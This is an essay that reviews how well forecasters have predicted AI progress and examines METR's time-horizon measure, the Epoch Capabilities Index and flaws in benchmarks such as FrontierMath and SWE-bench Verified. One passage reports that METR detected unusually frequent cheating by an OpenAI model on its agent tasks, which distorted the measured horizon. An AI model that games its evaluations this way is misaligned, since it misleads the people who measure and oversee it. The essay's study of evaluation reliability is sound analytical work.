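In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI scores on two tests, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), progress on both was much faster than forecast. In another contest Steinhardt held for 2023, the forecasters again guessed too low, although AI experts guessed even lower.

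AI researchers had similar trouble predicting less formal milestones. In mid-2022, AI Impacts asked them when AI would be able to write a high-school history essay, or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. They expected both to take years, but ChatGPT could arguably do them when OpenAI released it a few months later.

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from the 2022 persuasion tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled. Four of the outcomes were AI test scores, and both groups of forecasters had thought all four unlikely.

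| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better here, the reverse of what Steinhardt found, but that may be only because they expected more change. They also expected more change in climate technology, where this made their forecasts less accurate than superforecasters'. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount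 was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they work on, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

When the institute scored experts on questions in their own fields, they were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which made it slightly better than the no-change rule but not better than the trend rule.

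### The forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast that year's AI progress, and 421 replied. The results below come from Epoch AI's analysis. The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
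| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

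On the five tests, the median forecast was nearly exact twice, too low twice and too high once. These forecasts were much more accurate than those from 2021 and 2022, but different people made them. AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than AI researchers have predicted in surveys. About two-thirds also answered after o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so 40% was a much less bold forecast than it would have been before o3.

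The forecasters' written reasons help explain the errors. On Cybench, some forecasters ignored the existing trend because the tasks sounded hard, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters reasoned that scores usually rise quickly towards the maximum once they start climbing steeply. This reasoning was sensible, but the scores rose more slowly this time.

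Forecasters did worse at predicting how dangerous OpenAI would judge its own models to be. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question couldn't be scored. The Brier score for the other three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. But three related decisions by one company are a tiny sample, and most of the error comes from the weapons question, where many forecasters didn't expect models to help people with only basic training much.

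The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have produced about $22 billion from that higher starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

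The same forecasters greatly overestimated public concern about technology. Some thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a leading public issue within the year, but the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem barely moved.

### Early results for 2026

Some forecasts for the end of 2026 are already wrong. In late 2025, the median expert in LEAP forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The question settles on the best score, so the 2026 result will be at least 33%.

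The forecast error looks smaller when counted in problems rather than percentages. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's article, the set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% is about two problems. When they made it, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would still solve five or more about one time in twenty, and taking the best score from many attempts makes a lucky result more likely. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but five solved problems don't establish that AI reached the level they forecast for 2030 four years early.

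LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 became outdated just as quickly. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey, METR had already measured a time horizon almost as long as the forecast.

Broader predictions are harder to grade. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten qualitative forecasts made in January, including one that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a series of new AI proofs, the forecaster first judged that prediction wrong, but on a closer look found the case ambiguous.

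The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, has made 69 one-year predictions since 2018 and grades them itself as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its latest ten did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The report doesn't give probabilities for its predictions, so there is no way to tell whether a 48% hit rate is poor, and it might be good if the predicted events were all surprising.

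### AI 2027 and other forecasts of fast progress

Forecasters who expected the most from AI have mostly predicted advances too early. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by their own group, the AI Futures Project, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. It converted each numerical prediction into a pace, so a change expected to take six months that took nine would count as 67%.

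That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where events were mostly on schedule. The group averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating, and got between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group prefers the lower figure, with good reason, because it is less sure what computing power will achieve than how much of it companies will have.

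The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The company's valuation reached the predicted $500 billion, but around October instead of June.

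Progress on METR's time horizon at 80% success ran at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, and progress ran at 104% of the pace given by a corrected version of the model. The corrected comparison is useful for judging the model, but a track record should use the published graph, because that is what readers saw.

The group also judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, but this is harder to check. For example, it predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader objected that the group never specified how often. The group was more clearly wrong about how far the leading company would be ahead of its rivals. Its scenario assumed a lead of three to nine months, and the group now thinks the real gap is no more than two.

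The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) regraded the scenario in August 2026 and put the pace of progress at 70–90%, or about 75%. The rise from 65% in the first grading is weak evidence that AI progress sped up, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow.

The worst miss in the second grading was again public attention to AI, which hardly changed in the survey the group uses. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign of this. AI has sped up AI companies' software research less than the scenario predicted, and the group now thinks this is largely because it overestimated the speed-up that already existed in early 2025. Such errors about the present are common. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which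 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

Other forecasts of very fast progress have been graded less thoroughly. *Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade. The "on track" rating is generous, because a prediction can keep it for years and still fail.

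Company leaders' claims about AGI itself have hardly been tested, partly because the predicted dates for the boldest claims have not arrived. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date but puts the chance of this happening at around 6%, based on its own interpretation of what the company meant. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had predicted some intermediate steps. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether the forecast is on track until the date arrives.

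### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

Most groups underestimated AI systems' test scores, including Steinhardt's forecasters, the tournament's participants and LEAP's experts. The exceptions were people who already expected fast progress. Those in the 2025 survey were about right, and the forecasts in *AI 2027* were too high.

Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have not erred in a consistent direction. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue in 2025 and how highly OpenAI would rate its models' ability to help people make weapons. They overestimated public concern, and *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. The revenue figures are evidence against the second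 half of that view, since customers paid much more than even a group of enthusiasts had expected. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, but companies don't usually spend billions on tools they don't find useful.

There are also fewer separate surprises than studies. Steinhardt's first contest and the persuasion tournament both included questions on MATH and MMLU, so they partly count the same improvement twice. ChatGPT's essays came from the same advance in language models. The later surprises in mathematics and programming followed another advance, training models to reason at length before answering. One could reasonably count the whole list as two surprises, because each advance raised many scores at once.

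In the tournament, experts gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. How strongly this supports the experts' view of AI depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence. If all four had a single cause, together they would provide only about as much evidence as one result, a factor of two to four.

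In the 2025 survey, correcting for a run of low guesses by guessing higher would have improved two benchmark forecasts and worsened three. This rough test takes the median forecasts and increases every expected gain by half, starting from the scores in the table. The Cybench forecast would have risen from 62% to about 76%, much closer to the result of 82%, and the OSWorld forecast would also have improved. But the SWE-bench Verified forecast would have risen from 88% to 96%, when the result was 81%, and the accurate forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath would have become inaccurate. The forecast of public concern would also have been worse.

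A forecast can be too low even after the forecaster adjusts it for a recent speed-up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made in January 2026, of METR's time horizon at 50% success at the end of that year. The time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster predicted 24 hours to allow for the recent speed-up, but by early March thought even this was clearly too low.

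Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project corrected in the opposite direction, toward slower progress. When the group's earlier model gave December 2028 for AI that codes better than any human, he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. Nobody can confirm this until such AI exists, but the model did turn out to have flaws. Past errors seem most useful when they point to a specific fault, such as an outdated baseline or an ignored trend. A general rule of adjusting forecasts toward faster progress would have failed about as often as it worked.

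### From next year to the next decade

Success on short-term questions does little to show which forecaster's AGI date is right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the 2025 forecasters were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, so "naively" AI is on track for 2030. But participants with later dates forecast the year about as well, so the same reasoning would also put AI on track for those dates.

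In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and any of their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. A planner therefore can't resolve the disagreement about long-term risk by adopting the views of the most accurate short-range forecasters.

There is little research on long-range forecasting in other fields, and most of it is discouraging. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, as writing in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky hits. In Tetlock's earlier studies, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out. His later set of 25-year forecasts did better, but those were about slow-moving features of world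 politics, whereas AI capability changes quickly.

Reviews of past futurists are slightly more favorable. Holden Karnofsky judged their record "fine". The programmer Dan Luu found that people who explained everything with one big idea generally did badly, even when the idea was right, while people who knew their subject deeply and habitually studied their own errors did better. One such idea was that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, is supremely important. This is a reason for caution about AGI dates that depend mainly on one trend in computing power, although Luu's review is informal and he chose which futurists to include.

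Forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, even when the method keeps working, because errors in growth rates compound. In the 2025 survey, forecasters expected AI companies' revenue to grow 3.4-fold in a year, but with the corrected baseline it grew about 4.8-fold. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4 after one year. If both rates somehow continued for five years, it would be too low by a factor of more than five. Ten-year forecasts of AI also have to assume that the same trends will still matter, which is a worse problem than compounding errors.

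The next large test comes in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve and we can see whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do well over eight. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one.

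## How far can measured trends be extended?

In the 2022 persuasion tournament, neither experts nor superforecasters beat a rule that extended the current trend. For AI, the most quoted trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time. It was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A forecast that extends this trend depends on which years of data it uses, how reliable the AI has to be, and whether the measurements of the longest time horizons are meaningful.

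### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure so that test scores could be used to compare AI with people. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average that suits times differing by large factors). If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

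An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents mostly pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes people, $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing it, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

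METR repeats this for each model and plots the logarithm of $h$ against the model's release date. The points lie close to a straight line,

$$\log_2 h = \log_2 h_0 + \frac{d}{D}$$

where $h_0$ is the horizon at some starting date, $d$ is the number of days since then, and $D$ is the doubling time. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than steady growth did, and also better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway.

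A twelve-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it may be far from 50% on a particular twelve-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the code would often be much faster.

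### From twelve hours to a month

A working month is about 160 hours. Going from 12 hours to 160 takes

$$\log_2\frac{160}{12} \approx 3.7$$

doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time, and METR (2026) published several when it enlarged its task suite in January. The dates below start from the release of Opus 4.6 in early February 2026.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Month-long horizon, at the new rate |
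|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | early January 2027 |

The data don't determine which row to use. Someone who picks 89 days assumes that the next year will resemble 2024 and 2025 more than the whole period since GPT-2. That seems reasonable to forecasters who expect fast progress. Others see it as risky because the estimate is based on few models, and METR gives a confidence interval for the other two rates but not for this one.

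Estimated growth rates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but it had no fixed rule for choosing them, so another reasonable selection could give a different rate.

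All of these doubling times predate a correction that METR (2026) reported in March. A term in its fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the growth rate. With a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon doubles nearly eight times between the start of 2024 and late 2025. Cutting the final horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to roughly 93 days.

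Errors in the starting point matter less than the choice of growth rate. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really six hours, the month-long horizon arrives one doubling later, a delay of three months at the fastest rate and six and a half at the slowest. The choice between those rates moves the date by thirteen months.

### What changes at 80% reliability

An assistant that fails half the time is useful when checking its work is cheap. For other work, a higher success rate is more relevant, and the fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate $p$:

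$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. METR's published figures imply that Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. This corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.6.

At 80% success, getting from 70 minutes to 160 hours takes 7.1 doublings, compared with 3.7 at 50%. METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so the same doubling times give late October 2027, August 2028 and November 2029. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by ten months on the fastest trend and almost two years on the slowest.

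The formula's results for 99% success and for month-long tasks should not be trusted, because the formula's shape determines them almost entirely. With the same $\beta$, it gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds and an 18% chance of success on month-long tasks, although METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours. A METR note (2026) by one of the original paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. The note adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%.

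### Few long tasks

The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 have estimated times. Where METR could compare such estimates with measured times, about 80% were within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely than others to have overestimated times, so these errors probably inflate the best models' horizons. METR's rough adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR stresses that the size of the adjustment is very uncertain.

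A few tasks can also change the result substantially. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes its high scores on a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

A model's estimated 50% time horizon can fall even when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon dropped from twelve hours to nine. Unexpected failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and moves the crossing point to a shorter length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, as an improvement should.

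Confidence intervals for time horizons have widened as fewer tasks remain in METR's task suite that models fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would reach one month in November 2027 starting from the low end, or in July 2026, which has already passed, starting from the high end. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable on this suite.

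GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure. METR (2026) tested this OpenAI model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard agent set-up. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, no better than Opus 4.6 four months earlier. R&D World reports that discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The last figure would mean that AI had already passed the month-long mark. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

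### The November 2026 update

METR responded with longer tasks and published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then the press was reporting that the trend had held. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

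Astra's reported horizon of "about a work week" gives a rough test of the extrapolation. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from twelve hours, a doubling time of 89 days predicts a horizon of 62 hours by then, 131 days predicts 37, and 196 days predicts 25. A work week is about 40 hours, so the 131-day doubling time came closest. But the reported horizon is a rounded figure from a press report, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so part of the difference between the models may be due to the tests. From 40 hours, two more doublings at the new rate would bring the month-long horizon in about April 2027.

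The new tasks also included work that a program can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies train models heavily on problems with automatically checkable answers, so it isn't surprising that progress is fastest there. A month-long horizon would therefore mean that AI can often complete a month-long software task with a clear specification, not that it can do a researcher's job for a month.

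### Critics, and METR's replies

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR largely accepts the point about realism. It says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that agents do worse on messy tasks and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR also concedes in its note that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired.

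METR's best defence is that such errors mostly affect the level of the line and not its slope. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time doesn't change. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertain human times, failed human attempts and tasks that nobody completed, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

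The defence fails if the error grows with task length. METR might, for example, have hired stronger people for harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has raised a similar worry about the long tasks that have no measured times. If METR consistently misjudges their length, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

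Time horizons in other kinds of work have grown at similar rates, but their levels differ widely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. For computer tasks that require looking at a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. On at least one benchmark, longer tasks don't seem to be harder for models. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's chance of completing it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. The METR note says that its author still doesn't know why.

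The most serious challenge comes from data on real work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR had expected a gap because people who know a codebase work faster than newcomers, but Naam estimates that this explains at most a roughly tenfold difference. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the task length at which agents reach 80% success at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than METR's trend.

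OpenAI's figures suggest faster progress in the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, than in the 80% horizon. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

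This fit is crude, because a two-parameter curve always fits two points perfectly, and the researchers may have been giving their agents different work by October. But it suggests how Naam and METR can both be roughly right. Agents at OpenAI seem to be succeeding at long tasks more often without becoming much more dependable on short ones. If so, METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons grow together may not carry over to real work, in which case the 80% dates above would be too early for that work.

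### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's trend rests on one collection of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work, because nobody ran the old models on the new tests and the new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Epoch AI instead assumes that each model has a single ability $C$, and that each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The expected score is then

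$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

and Epoch AI looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models that took both an easy test and a hard one link the two, much as one can rank two chess players who have never met through the opponents they share.

The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, because Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a 10% higher score can't be read as 10% more capability. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, so the faster rate has roughly continued.

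Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double every four months if models gained 15 points a year, and every seven and a half months if they gained 8. METR's own doubling times are close to these, which is some evidence that its trend isn't a quirk of its tasks, though the evidence is only partly independent because the rule comes from models that METR measured. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google also suggest that the rule does not hold for real work.

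A single number, such as the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, does not show how uneven a model's abilities are. A model that improved greatly at mathematics but not at all at office work could gain as many points as one that improved a little at both.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks one dangerous skill rather than general capability. It estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, and it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models were above its earlier trend. It also estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. A narrow trend like this is probably more useful to a security agency than a general index, because the tasks are close to what the agency is worried about.

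### Breaks, causes and slowdowns

A change in the rate of growth shows up in a trend line only after a delay. Suppose the doubling time went from four months to eight. After six months, the time horizon would be 1.7 times shorter than the old trend predicted, which is within METR's usual error of about a factor of two in each direction. After a year it would be 2.8 times shorter, and the slowdown would start to be visible. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are somewhat more precise, but new models arrive irregularly, which makes a slowdown harder to detect. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring systems to detect such breaks instead of just extrapolating, so they suggest tracking several indicators at once.

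It is also hard to tell a one-off jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says that the scores of publicly released models fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. Adding the models that Anthropic has used internally makes a lasting acceleration look more likely, with progress since October 2025 at roughly twice the earlier rate (interval 1.3 to 3 times).

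The two readings lead to different forecasts. Going from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about two years at 131 days per doubling. A one-off jump worth one doubling shortens this to 20 months, and a lasting doubling of the trend's speed to one year.

Even when growth has clearly accelerated, the trend alone doesn't show why. METR judged that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If AI is speeding up its own development, growth could continue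 to accelerate, but if spending is responsible, growth should slow when spending slows.

The same problem arises when a government considering limits on large training runs wants to know how much they would delay a given capability. METR's data come from years without such limits. Compute and time horizons both grew quickly throughout those years, so the trend line fits equally well whether growth in compute caused all of the progress or only half. Suppose that horizons are doubling every four months and the growth rate of compute then halves. The doubling time would rise to eight months if growth in compute had caused all of the progress, but only to a little over five if it had caused half.

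## Can the test scores behind the forecasts be trusted?

METR and Epoch AI calculate their trends from test scores, so faults in the tests carry over into the trends. These faults can make AI look either more or less capable than it is, so a forecaster can't correct for them by lowering every score.

### Saturation

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI first published in November 2024, when older tests no longer separated the best models. In July 2025, Epoch AI added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4. Most of the writers were professors and postdocs, who spent weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位, reports that the best score when Tier 4 launched was about 5%. It also reports that Epoch AI wrote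 that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, by OpenAI's own measurement.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 problems had been impossible to get right in the original version, leaving them out would raise the launch score only from about 5% to about 8%.

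Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated once AI systems had between them solved every problem at least once. The more serious difficulty for forecasters is that a score near 100% says little about how good the model is. Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 problems it hasn't made public, so 97.6% presumably means 40 right answers. Under the curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is roughly

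$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n\,s(1-s)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of problems, $s$ is the share solved and $\alpha$ is the slope of the curve. With 41 problems, the error is about three times as large at 97.6% as at 50%. It would take about 430 problems of the same difficulty to measure Astra as precisely as 41 problems measure a model that solves half of them.

A test can also be too hard to be informative. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and a program to check the proofs. Astra solved two and the others solved none. Taken alone, these results would suggest that AI can do very little research mathematics, even though Tier 4 scores alone would suggest that it can do nearly all of it.

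AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad surprised forecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament, but the same problem makes that result less informative. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* finds that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Forecasters who had given a gold medal a low probability were still wrong, but the medal didn't reveal much new ability.

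### Faulty tasks

The June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. According to 量子位, OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used two AI models to look for suspicious problems and had mathematicians check each one. Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models most, because those models would otherwise have got the problems right.

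SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, had a similar problem. Its 500 tasks come from public projects, and a model passes a task if its fix passes the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a function with the exact name `get_annotation`. Others checked for fixes to additional bugs that weren't in the description.

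That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If models need inside knowledge to pass them, the highest score possible without it is about 84%. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best was 80.9%. Since that is close to the ceiling, the forecasts may have been too high because of the faulty tasks, and not because AI progressed more slowly than expected.

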